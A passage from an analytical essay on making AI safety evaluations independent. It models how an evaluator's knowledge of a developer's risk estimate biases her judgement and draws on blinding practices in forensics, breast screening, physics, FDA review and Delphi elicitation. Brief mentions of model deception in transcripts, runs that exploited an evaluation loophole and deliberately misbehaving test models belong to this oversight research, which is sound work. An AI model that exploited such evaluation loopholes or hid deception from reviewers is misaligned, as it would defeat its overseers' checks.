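A reader who knows $w$ can undo the damage completely by rearranging the formula:

$$E=\frac{R-wD}{1-w}.$$

Suppose the developer says 4 per cent, the evaluator reports 7.2 per cent and the reader knows that $w$ is 0.8. Then $E$ is 20 per cent, and the best combined estimate is the average of 4 and 20, or 12 per cent, which is higher than either published figure. For any $w$ below 1, a reader who knows $w$ learns as much from the two reports as from two independent assessors.

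But the calculation is very sensitive to $w$. With the same two published figures, $E$ would be 9 per cent at $w=0.36$ and 36 per cent at $w=0.9$. Rounding also matters, since at $w=0.8$ a one-point error in $R$ becomes a five-point error in $E$.

If an evaluator says only "we agree", readers cannot work out what she would have estimated independently. Suppose this means that her reported estimate is within 3 points of the developer's 4 per cent. Her independent estimate could be at most 7 per cent if she gave the developer's figure no weight ($w=0$), but as high as 19 per cent if she gave it a weight of $w=0.8$. Verbal ratings such as METR's "low" create the same problem.

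Asking the evaluator afterwards what she would have thought on her own doesn't solve the problem either. In the same experiment, Koehler and Beauregard told students who had seen the earlier guess to answer as if they hadn't. Their answers were still a median of 20 years from the guess, compared with 55 years for students who hadn't seen it. In the model, that suggests a $w$ of roughly 0.6 (about 0.4 using mean distances), even though following the instruction perfectly would have meant a $w$ of zero. Most of these students knew little about the dates, so a safety evaluator with weeks of test results should do better, but she would still have no way to check that she had succeeded.

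### Dangers that both parties miss

So far the model covers a single risk that both parties have thought of. A second opinion is also valuable because the evaluator may find a danger the developer overlooked, and that value is calculated differently.

The percentages that follow are illustrations. Nobody knows the real rates at which developers or evaluators miss dangers, because nobody has a complete list of dangers to check them against. If the developer misses a fraction $p_1$ and the evaluator misses a fraction $p_2$, the fraction they both miss is

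$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the error correlation, the degree to which they tend to miss the same dangers. If each misses 20 per cent independently, both miss 4 per cent. With an error correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 per cent, and the evaluator is catching only 40 per cent of what the developer missed.

Now suppose that reading the developer's material makes the evaluator better at her job and halves her own misses to 10 per cent. The share that both miss becomes

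$$0.02+0.12\rho,$$

which is below the 4 per cent from independent blind work only while $\rho$ is less than about 0.17. So an evaluator who has become twice as good can still leave more dangers undetected, even if the error correlation is fairly low.

This is easier to see by counting. Imagine 100 dangers, of which the developer has found 80.

| Evaluator | Misses among the developer's 80 | Misses among the other 20 | Her total misses | Missed by both | $\rho$ |
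|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works blind | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Informed, better at finding every danger | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Informed, better only on listed dangers | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Informed, worse on unlisted dangers | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |

All three informed evaluators miss 10 dangers, so anyone scoring them individually would rate them equally. They differ in how many of the 20 unlisted dangers they catch, and only that number matters for finding dangers nobody has noticed. Reading a list mostly helps evaluators catch the dangers on it. The fault-tree experiments give some reason to expect the result in the bottom row, since even mechanics neglected causes that were missing from the page.

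The developer's material could also help her find unlisted dangers. Without it, she might need another week to learn how the system works, and she could use that week to look for new problems instead. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and software engineers have faced a similar one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies systems that run several versions of a program as a safeguard, and examines when testing makes each version more reliable but also makes the versions more alike.

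### A second argument aimed at the first

Disclosure saves time, but a stronger reason for it is that an evaluator who has read the developer's safety argument can design her own argument to cover its weak points. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) analyses this for safety-critical systems such as nuclear reactor protection software.

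In one of their examples, an argument gives 90 per cent confidence in a safety claim if its assumptions are true, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they are false. Treating the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, confidence falls to $0.9\times0.9$, or 81 per cent. A second argument of the same quality raises it to $0.9(1-r)$, where $r$ is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

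- If the assumptions always fail together, $r$ is 10 per cent and the second argument adds nothing.
- If $r$ is 5 per cent, confidence rises to 85.5 per cent.
- If $r$ is 1 per cent, as it would be with independent assumptions, confidence reaches 89.1 per cent.

A second argument designed to avoid the weaknesses of the first could bring $r$ *below* 1 per cent and so do better than an independent one. The numerical gain here is tiny, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound arguments are no better than one, which caps confidence at 90 per cent. Without that cap, independent arguments would give about 97 per cent. Bloomfield and Littlewood are also wary of claims to have done better than independence, since engineers are suspicious of similar claims about software design. An argument that avoids the first one's assumptions would probably need more evidence.

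METR's May 2026 review is a partial example of how seeing a developer's argument can help an evaluator. METR replaced Anthropic's inadequate evidence with its own measurements. An evaluator who hadn't seen Anthropic's argument could have made the same measurements, but wouldn't have known which gap in the argument they needed to fill.

### Errors shared without any contact

The model assumed that the developer and the evaluator would make unrelated errors if they never communicated. That is optimistic, because they may use the same tests, have similar training or share a belief about how AI systems fail. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for the number of independent experts that $J$ equally good experts are worth when every pair has an error correlation of $\rho$:

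$$n=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation between experts' errors is $\rho=0.5$, two experts are worth 1.33 independent ones, and no number of experts can be worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models judged separately, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model.

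Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the correlation was even higher on forecasting questions, which have definite answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three AI models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

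A developer and an evaluator who both use language models to grade transcripts could miss the same misbehaviour even if they never communicate. Using better graders may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more correlated errors.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation, from the engineers Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are harder than others.

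Difficulty alone can produce a large correlation between the developer's errors and the evaluator's. Suppose 80 of the 100 dangers are easy and each party misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 20 are hard and each misses 80 per cent. Each still misses 20 dangers overall. Even if they never communicate, they will both miss about 13 of the same dangers, mostly hard ones, and their error correlation will be 0.56. Blinding the evaluator would help very little here, because she would miss most of the hard dangers whatever she had read. An evaluator with different methods or expertise would help more, because she would find different dangers hard.

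### When one good judgement is enough

Blinding protects the value of a second opinion, but sometimes a decision-maker wants a single opinion that is as good as possible. A regulator with a day to decide whether an AI model may be released might read only the evaluator's report. In the model, that report carries as much information as two assessors' estimates if the evaluator gave the developer's equally good estimate half the weight, but only as much as one assessor's if she worked blind.

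Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Users who saw other people's forecasts made more accurate forecasts but gave less weight to their private information, and the average forecast became less accurate. In a pilot experiment on 13 stocks, users forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers, then could see them and revise. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. According to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the Estimize average beat Wall Street's 64 per cent of the time when users couldn't see each other's forecasts and nearly 57 per cent of the time when they could. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

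Safety evaluation rarely has a crowd, which makes the Estimize result less relevant than it seems. If $k$ evaluators all read the same $D$ and a reader averages only their reports, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(w^2+\frac{(1-w)^2}{k}\right).$$

This is smaller than the blind variance, $\sigma^2/k$, when $w$ is below $2/(k+1)$. At $w=0.36$, seeing $D$ makes the average more accurate with up to four evaluators and less accurate with five or more. With 16 forecasters, about the number behind a typical Estimize average, their reports would be worth only 6.4 independent ones. Chains of evaluators who also read each other's reports need a separate analysis.

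A reader of a safety review usually has the developer's estimate as well, and in that case blind work has the advantage if both evaluators are equally good. But working blind may make an evaluator less accurate, because she will lack information that the developer could have given her. Suppose her error variance rises to $v$ times what it would have been. The simple average of her estimate and the developer's is still better than the average of $D$ and $R$ if

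$$v<1+2w^2.$$

At $w=0.36$, blinding the evaluator is worthwhile only if it raises her error variance by less than 26 per cent. At $w=0.8$, it is worthwhile even if it doubles her error variance.

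## Blind and parallel review

Blinding means keeping specified information from an assessor until she has recorded a judgement. In parallel review, two parties assess the same question at the same time, and neither knows the other's result. Forensic scientists, radiologists and physicists sometimes hide answers from colleagues they trust, because expectations can bias even an honest expert. The US drug regulator does not blind its reviewers, but it gives them the data to redo the analysis.

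| Practice | Hidden information | Who doesn't see it | When they see it | If there is a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sequential unmasking | The suspect's fingerprint or other reference sample | The examiner | After recording what the crime-scene evidence shows | Limits apply to changing the record |
| Blind verification | The first examiner's conclusion and notes | The second examiner | After reaching a conclusion | Discussion, then a panel or outside laboratory |
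| Blinded mammogram reading in England | The first reader's decision | The second reader | Not before saving an opinion | A third reader or a group decides |
| Blind analysis in physics | The result | The people analysing the data | After fixing the method | The team follows a rule it chose in advance |
| Drug regulator's reanalysis | Nothing | Nobody | From the start | Another reviewer analyses the data again |

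### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect

A fingerprint examiner must eventually see the suspect's print to do her job. But once she has seen it, she may start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene, as the first examiner did in the Mayfield case. Under sequential unmasking, which Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008, the examiner studies the crime-scene print and records what she sees before she receives the suspect's print. She can change her record afterwards if she documents each change.

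*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) argues that this is too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes the bias visible without removing it. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes examiners can make. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but never delete them. Under a cap of two, the examiner in the Mayfield case could not have altered five of his seven original marks.

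Another option is for the examiner to label each part of her analysis by confidence before she sees the suspect's print, for instance green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. Changing a red judgement later is easy to justify, but changing a green one could trigger a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it. If much of the analysis is red, several examiners can study the crime-scene print separately and agree on what it shows before any of them sees a suspect's print.

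A fingerprint examiner sometimes notices a mistake in her first analysis only after seeing the suspect's print, and a strict limit on changes could force her to keep it. Sending changes to a second examiner seems better than forbidding them, since it makes changes harder but still possible.

In 2021 Dror and Kukucka extended the method to forensic work that involves no comparison with a suspect. Their version orders all the relevant information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before learning anything else about the death. In an example from *Biased and Biasing*, a detective watches camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said. The criteria can conflict (a confession is both highly relevant and highly biasing), so someone still has to decide the order in each case. CSAFE's *A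 Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool to help laboratories do this.

Evidence that hiding information improves forensic conclusions is mixed. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint experts and students different amounts of background about a case before they compared fingerprints and shoe prints. Withholding the background made no difference. However, sequential unmasking delays when examiners see the suspect's print, whereas this experiment varied how much background they received.

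### A second examiner who doesn't know the first answer

Most fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner check at least some conclusions. In open verification, she knows the first examiner's conclusion and may have his notes, while in blind verification she has neither. Withholding the notes matters as much as withholding the conclusion, because an image with twelve matching features circled reveals the conclusion.

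Nobody has shown that blind verification is more accurate than non-blind verification. *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from OSAC, the body that coordinates US forensic standards, reports that no complete, well-designed and published study compares the costs and benefits of the two. OSAC's documents recommend blind verification in several circumstances without supporting data. Blind verification is also expensive. A commenter asked ASB, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, to make blind verification the default in its guidance on resolving disagreements, and ASB refused.

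Open verification can work well. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 examiners and then sent some of their conclusions to other participants for checking. Verifiers who knew one earlier conclusion accepted none of 15 wrong matches, and those who knew two accepted 3 of 85.

Those figures are impressive, but the errors may have been easy to catch. Of the 42 wrong matches that examiners made in the first part of the study, 35 looked like clerical slips, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right. Fifteen wrong matches is also a small sample. If verifiers accepted 18 per cent of wrong matches, they would still reject all 15 about one time in twenty. And since no group worked blind, the study can't show whether blinding would have caught the other three errors.

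Knowing earlier conclusions may even have made the examiners too cautious. They confirmed 94 per cent of correct matches when they knew one earlier conclusion but only 73 per cent when they knew two. Differences between the prints used in the two conditions could explain some of the gap. But in Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim's *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (2009), 28 specialists who saw another examiner's conclusions were more cautious than a control group of 15 who compared the same prints without seeing any conclusions. Blinding might therefore prevent overcorrection as well as deference.

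Blind checks produce disagreements that somebody has to settle. Gische and Thompson report in *Disagreements in Technical Work* that the FBI used to send a dispute up the management chain until the two examiners agreed or the laboratory's director decided. This process set the examiners against each other, and the disputes were often about borderline prints on which research could not show who was right.

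The FBI's newer procedure for resolving disagreements between examiners uses a panel. Three other examiners each study the prints blind and mark what they see, but are told not to form a conclusion yet. They then meet, compare their marks and recommend an answer, which need not be unanimous. A technical leader who has not compared the prints hears the arguments and decides. The final report states that a panel resolved a disagreement. The FBI used the procedure three times in roughly its first year, which suggests that handling disagreements carefully need not be a large burden.

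### A million mammograms

Breast screening offers much better data. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When a centre used blinding, the software displayed "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The second reader was blinded for 34 per cent of the women.

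| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagrees after the first recalls | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled, after any dispute is settled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Second readers who knew that the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests apparently objected about one-seventh less often. A third reader or a group reviewed every disagreement. If the second reader copied a mistaken recall, there was usually no disagreement to review, and the woman came back for tests she didn't need. Blind second readers disputed more of the mistaken recalls, and the review cleared some of those women.

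The benefit was small. Blinding was associated with about two fewer recalls and about two more disagreements per 1,000 women, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues recommend blind reading for centres that review disagreements, which seems reasonable when it only requires changing a software setting.

This small benefit may not all come from blinding, because nobody assigned blinding at random. Fourteen centres were classed as blind, 23 as not blind and six as mixed. First readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09 per cent against 5.35). Second readers recalled 4.73 per cent where they were blind and 5.18 per cent where they were not. Differences between centres could therefore explain more than half of the second readers' gap, although first readers might also behave differently when they know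 a colleague will see their opinion. The six mixed centres showed a similar fall in recalls, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect.

Among women attending for the first time, second readers recalled 2.3 per cent of those the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see that decision. Since a developer's verdict is nearly always reassuring, this is some reason to worry less about AI evaluators. But first readers clear about 95 per cent of women, so a second reader learns little from an all-clear. An evaluator learns much more from a developer's all-clear for a model near a danger threshold, and could be influenced much more by it.

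In a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, the screening programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. It caught 83 per cent of cancers when second readers didn't know the first reader's decision and 76 per cent when they did. Blinding also raised the share of women recalled from 2.9 to 3.3 per cent, and more of those recalled had biopsies that found nothing harmful. The two countries' different ways of handling disagreements very likely explain why blinding increased recalls in the Netherlands but reduced them in England.

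A second reader costs money whether or not she is blinded. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, also from the southern Netherlands, reports that adding a blinded second reader raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women. The recall rate rose from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent, or about seven or eight more recalls for each extra cancer detected.

Some services make blinding optional, so the first reader's opinion can still influence the second. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in Scotland, where the second reader began blind but could choose to look at the first opinion. Readers agreed more when the senior reader went first and the junior second, whereas the order would not have mattered if they had judged independently. The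 records don't show who looked, but junior readers probably had the strongest reason to.

de Vries and colleagues found no sign that this deference harmed patients, although they lacked data on cancers that appeared between screenings. They suggest that newly qualified readers might benefit from seeing an experienced colleague's opinion. The same could be true of a new safety evaluator, but then her agreement should not count as a separate check.

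### Hiding the result from the people who calculate it

Physicists have a different problem, because there may be no earlier assessor whose conclusions could be hidden. Instead, a team may keep adjusting its own analysis until the answer looks right. A researcher who gets a surprising result looks for mistakes, while one who gets the expected result may stop looking and publish. If mistakes push results in both directions, this removes the mistakes that lead to surprising results and leaves the rest. Anthropic did something similar when it followed up only on the survey answers that implied a higher risk.

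Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early solution. The physicist Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the calculation needed an angle in his apparatus. He didn't measure that angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish, so he could check his work without knowing the answer.

Modern teams usually have a computer disguise the data. A program might add a secret number to every result. The team can then find bugs and compare parts of the data without knowing whether the final figure agrees with theory. Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter wanted other sciences to adopt the practice. Christensen, a project scientist at the research-transparency group BITSS, quotes their rule that researchers must finish all analytical decisions and all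 debugging before they see the relevant results.

Blind analysis only works if the team accepts the result once it is revealed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires a collaboration to agree to accept the result without changing any step of the analysis. The team can tune its methods on control data or on early real data, but must leave that early data out of the final result. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception when it would look stupid not to make a change. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate appeared at midnight on the first weekend of the month. When several groups analyse the same data, the collaboration should also decide in advance how to present the combined result, so that nobody can choose the most attractive answer.

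The evidence that physics needs blind analysis is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Klein and Roodman, in their 2005 review of the method, found "at least" circumstantial evidence that bias had affected earlier measurements. In one suggestive case, a research group claimed to have discovered free quarks. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the result depended on several corrections and on choices about which runs to include, and he suggested a blind analysis. The group published no more results on free quarks.

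Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, disagrees with Klein and Roodman about the value of blinding. He points out that it began in experiments on people, who can respond to an experimenter's unintended hints. Electrons can't, but a physicist can still stop checking too soon, so this doesn't seem a strong objection. A stronger objection is that blind analysis usually takes longer, which matters to an evaluator who has ten business days.

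### Giving reviewers the raw data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets its reviewers see a drug company's conclusions, and gives them data on individual patients so they can test those conclusions themselves. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA guide to its review process, a medical reviewer might examine a group of patients the company never analysed separately. She might also disagree about which patients the company should have counted, and recalculate the drug's effectiveness with her own selection. If her answer differs from the company's, she is likely to ask the statistical reviewer to reanalyse the data too.

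The FDA's own analysis can uncover problems even though everyone knows the company's answer. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, researchers described a pattern in which important trials met their main goals, but the agency's analysis then revealed critical risks or flawed methods. Journal reviewers rarely have the raw data, and the researchers thought ordinary peer review was not strict enough to vet such trials.

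Access to raw data also gives a regulator more ways to find the answer it wants. The US health department's inspector general examined 24 drugs that the FDA had approved through a faster route, and had concerns about three. For two of these, the FDA had considered analyses outside the company's original plan, contrary to recommended practice. It approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. A new analysis can expose a hidden risk, but it can also get a failed drug approved, and a plan written in advance helps outsiders tell which happened.

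Raw data could help AI evaluators in the same way. If METR had seen the original answers to Anthropic's employee survey and the full text of the follow-up conversations, it could have found the miscounted answer itself, even after reading Anthropic's summary.

### What AI evaluators could copy

The physicists' rule of fixing the method first is the easiest to copy. Before testing a model, evaluators would write down the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the score that would count as alarming. They would also decide whether to count awkward runs, such as those that exploited a loophole in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, before anyone knows how that choice would affect the result.

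Small choices can add up even when each is defensible. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score a test, and each gives an unbiased estimate of a true failure rate of 20 per cent, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who sees all five results and reports the lowest will report about 16.5 per cent on average. She can honestly defend the method she used, even though she chose it because of its result.

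Fixing everything in advance could leave evaluators stuck with a bad test, such as one whose software stops a capable model from using its tools. They could avoid much of this problem by practising on an older model or on tasks left out of the final score. If they still find a fault after seeing the results, they can correct it and publish both scores. Blinding can't help if the pass mark was too generous from the start, so the developer should not choose it alone.

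Evaluators could also read transcripts without the developer's labels. If a developer marks a transcript as "harmless confusion", an evaluator who sees the label may never seriously consider deception. Hiding earlier labels helped the AI grader in the marketing experiment. For human evaluators, someone outside the reviewing team would remove the labels, scores and comments, and keep a copy of them for later comparison.

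Removing labels isn't enough if the developer sends only the transcripts that worried it, because the evaluator can infer that each one was flagged. Suppose a developer has flagged 20 of its 1,000 transcripts as suspicious. An evaluator could receive those 20 mixed in random order with 180 chosen at random from the rest. If she finds serious problems in 9 of the 180, then about 49 of the 980 unflagged transcripts probably contain serious problems that the developer missed. She could not have estimated that from the 20 flagged transcripts alone.

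The most expensive option is to use two teams. Both would have the same access to the model and the same technical instructions, but only one would read the developer's safety conclusions. This would supply the judgement that METR's published reviews lack. If the developer estimates a risk at 4 per cent, the informed team at 8 and the blind team at 20, then knowing the developer's answer may have moved the informed team three-quarters of the way towards it:

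$$w=\frac{20-8}{20-4}=0.75.$$

One such comparison would prove little, since two blind teams could also disagree by 12 points, and some of the movement would be legitimate learning. A few dozen comparisons would be much more informative. Evaluators could keep the cost down by using a blind team only for the most important question in a review, or only in a random selection of reviews. The blind team could also do only part of the work, such as writing its own list of dangers.

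The teams need to agree beforehand on what to do when they disagree, because a developer that could choose the rule after seeing the verdicts could choose the outcome. The rule can matter more than the blinding. Suppose each team recognises 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, with independent errors. If the developer has to act whenever either team flags a model, as in Dutch screening, the system catches 96 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 19 per cent of safe ones. If a third, equally good team settles disagreements, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly stops 3 per cent. If both teams have to flag a model, it catches only 64 per cent, fewer than one team would catch alone.

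### When the evaluator can guess the verdict

Blind review works only if the blind team doesn't already know the developer's conclusions. Once a company has released a model and published its system card, an evaluator can avoid reading the card but will struggle to avoid the news coverage. She can still read transcripts from several models without knowing which model produced each one, although an experienced evaluator may recognise a model by its style. To judge the model as a whole, evaluators have to be blinded before its release.

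Even then, the request for a review can reveal the company's conclusion. If a company asks for an assessment two weeks before a planned launch, the evaluator can infer that it expects to find the model safe enough. If it releases only models whose risk it puts below 5 per cent, she knows that its estimate is below 5, but not whether it is 4.5 or 0.5, what its reasons are, or which tests worried its staff. Hiding those details is still worthwhile, although the company's approval alone might influence her, as the mere presence of an earlier score influenced some AI graders.

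Companies could make the request for evaluation less revealing by submitting models on a fixed schedule, before deciding whether to release them. They could also submit several models at once, including some they don't intend to release and one they deliberately trained to misbehave. The evaluator would then have reason to expect that some models should fail, and her results on the deliberately bad model would show how good she is at finding problems. This would take more of her time, and a company might worry about sharing models it had meant to keep internal.

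Evaluators who work inside a company will find it especially hard to stay blind to its conclusions. The English mammogram readers could have found the first opinion in the paper notes, but they rarely had time to look. An evaluator with employee-like access may spend weeks talking to people who know the company's conclusions and have no reason to hide them. A blind team would probably have to work outside the company, with one person passing on technical questions and removing anything from the answers that reveals those conclusions.

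Some of a reviewer's expectations come from outside the case. Dror and colleagues list examiners' past experience and the culture of their organisation among the sources of bias, alongside the evidence, the reference samples and the case information. METR's reviewers had agreed with Anthropic in five rounds of reviews by November 2026, so they may open the next report already expecting to agree. Redacting the report would not change that expectation. Including a few people who have never reviewed Anthropic might help, provided they record their views before their colleagues tell them how the earlier reviews went.

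## Private first estimates and the Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other while keeping a record of what each of them thought beforehand. They answer a question privately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. The photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows the participants in separate cubicles.

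Unlike a review that stays blind throughout, the Delphi method lets an evaluator benefit from what the developer knows, but only after she has written down her own estimate.

### Seven experts and a bombing question

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The experts then filled in further questionnaires, and between rounds the researchers gave them selected information about what the others thought. The final answers ranged from 167 to 360, which reduced the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about 2.

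Nobody ever found out the right answer, so the trial showed that the experts came to agree, but not that they got any closer to the truth. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports the same narrowing in most of RAND's exercises, with the spread of estimates shrinking from each round to the next.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure:

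1. Each expert privately lists the issues that matter.
2. A facilitator merges the lists into one questionnaire.
3. Each expert privately answers it with numbers.
4. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range may have to give their reasons, anonymously.
5. The experts revise, and the facilitator repeats the exercise until the answers settle down. The group's answer is the mean or median of the last round.

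Anonymity helps protect people's judgments from the influence of status. The head of the FBI's fingerprint unit trusted the Mayfield identification partly because he knew who had made it. Anonymity also lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

The private first round protects each expert from the influence of the others' answers. In the classical Delphi, it also protects them from someone else's framing, because they list the issues themselves before seeing a questionnaire. An evaluator using this form would have written her own list of pathways to sabotage before seeing Anthropic's nine. Most people who run a Delphi skip the listing step to save time, and experiments on the method nearly always start from ready-made questions, so there is very little evidence on how much that step helps.

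Controlled feedback stops the most talkative person from dominating, since the facilitator reports everyone's answers. It also gives the facilitator a lot of power over what the experts learn, so the facilitator should not work for the developer. Delphi usefully asks people at both extremes for their reasons. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, invited anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer, whereas Anthropic's staff survey followed up only on the alarming answers.

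### Adding a conversation

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private first round but lets the experts talk afterwards. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets it out for ecologists and conservation scientists, who often have to rely on expert judgement. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), the experts first clarify what the questions mean, then privately give a best estimate and a range. They see how their answers compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. They then privately estimate again, and the facilitator combines the second estimates.

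In the four-step version of the questions, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies inside the range. Asking for the range before the best guess is sensible, since Rowe and Wright warn that people who name a middle value first tend to anchor on it and give too narrow a range.

The discussion doesn't have to end in consensus. Evaluators will often discover that they were answering different questions. Suppose one gives a 3 per cent chance that a model will sabotage safety research and another gives 15 per cent. If the first was considering only deliberate sabotage and the second also counted careless work, they may not disagree about the model. If they exchanged only numbers, they would both move towards 9 per cent, which would not be an estimate of either risk.

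It is unclear whether discussion makes the final estimates more accurate. Rowe and Wright found six studies comparing Delphi with a similar method that lets participants talk between rounds of private estimates. The method with discussion did better in two studies, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three.

### Whether revision makes people more accurate

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of the published experiments, is the best-known summary of the evidence and is favourable to Delphi. Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

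The score of 12 to 2 overstates Delphi's advantage. Only five of the 12 studies found a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than worse, by a margin that could be chance, or only under some conditions. A later experiment, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), gave 227 people ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference between the methods. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on eight.

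Comparing the last round to the first is also a problem, because people may improve simply by thinking about a question again. Some experimenters checked this with control groups who answered repeatedly without feedback. In these experiments, feedback turned out to be useless or even harmful, but it usually consisted of only averages.

Sharing reasons seems to work better than sharing an average. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people the group's average between rounds, gave others the group's reasons without an average, and gave the rest nothing. The people who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their accuracy improved most, because the changes they made tended to be in the right direction. An evaluator can learn from an average that her estimate is unusual, which is a poor reason to change it, whereas she might learn from a colleague's reasons about a test she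 hadn't heard of.

The effect of a Delphi also depends on the panel's expertise. In a 1971 study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. A Delphi might therefore make a panel of cybersecurity specialists more accurate about hacking but less accurate about biological weapons.

Harold Sackman, also of RAND, had attacked the method in his 1975 *Delphi Critique*. He argued that its users had no systematic way to decide who counted as an expert, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from lay people's, and that the feedback produced "manipulated group suggestion" instead of real consensus. Helmer replied that the attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions. Sackman was too sweeping, given the later results from studies in which participants shared their reasons, but he was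 largely right about the version in which people see an average and move towards it.

### More agreement, same error

The most influential modern evidence on this comes from a Zurich experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

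When students saw others' answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply, but the group's overall error barely changed. The students also became more confident. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so the range was a worse guide to the truth after the exchange than before it.

This doesn't mean that the students learned nothing. If we measure error by squared distance from the truth, then for any set of estimates

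$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average individual error}-\text{diversity},$$

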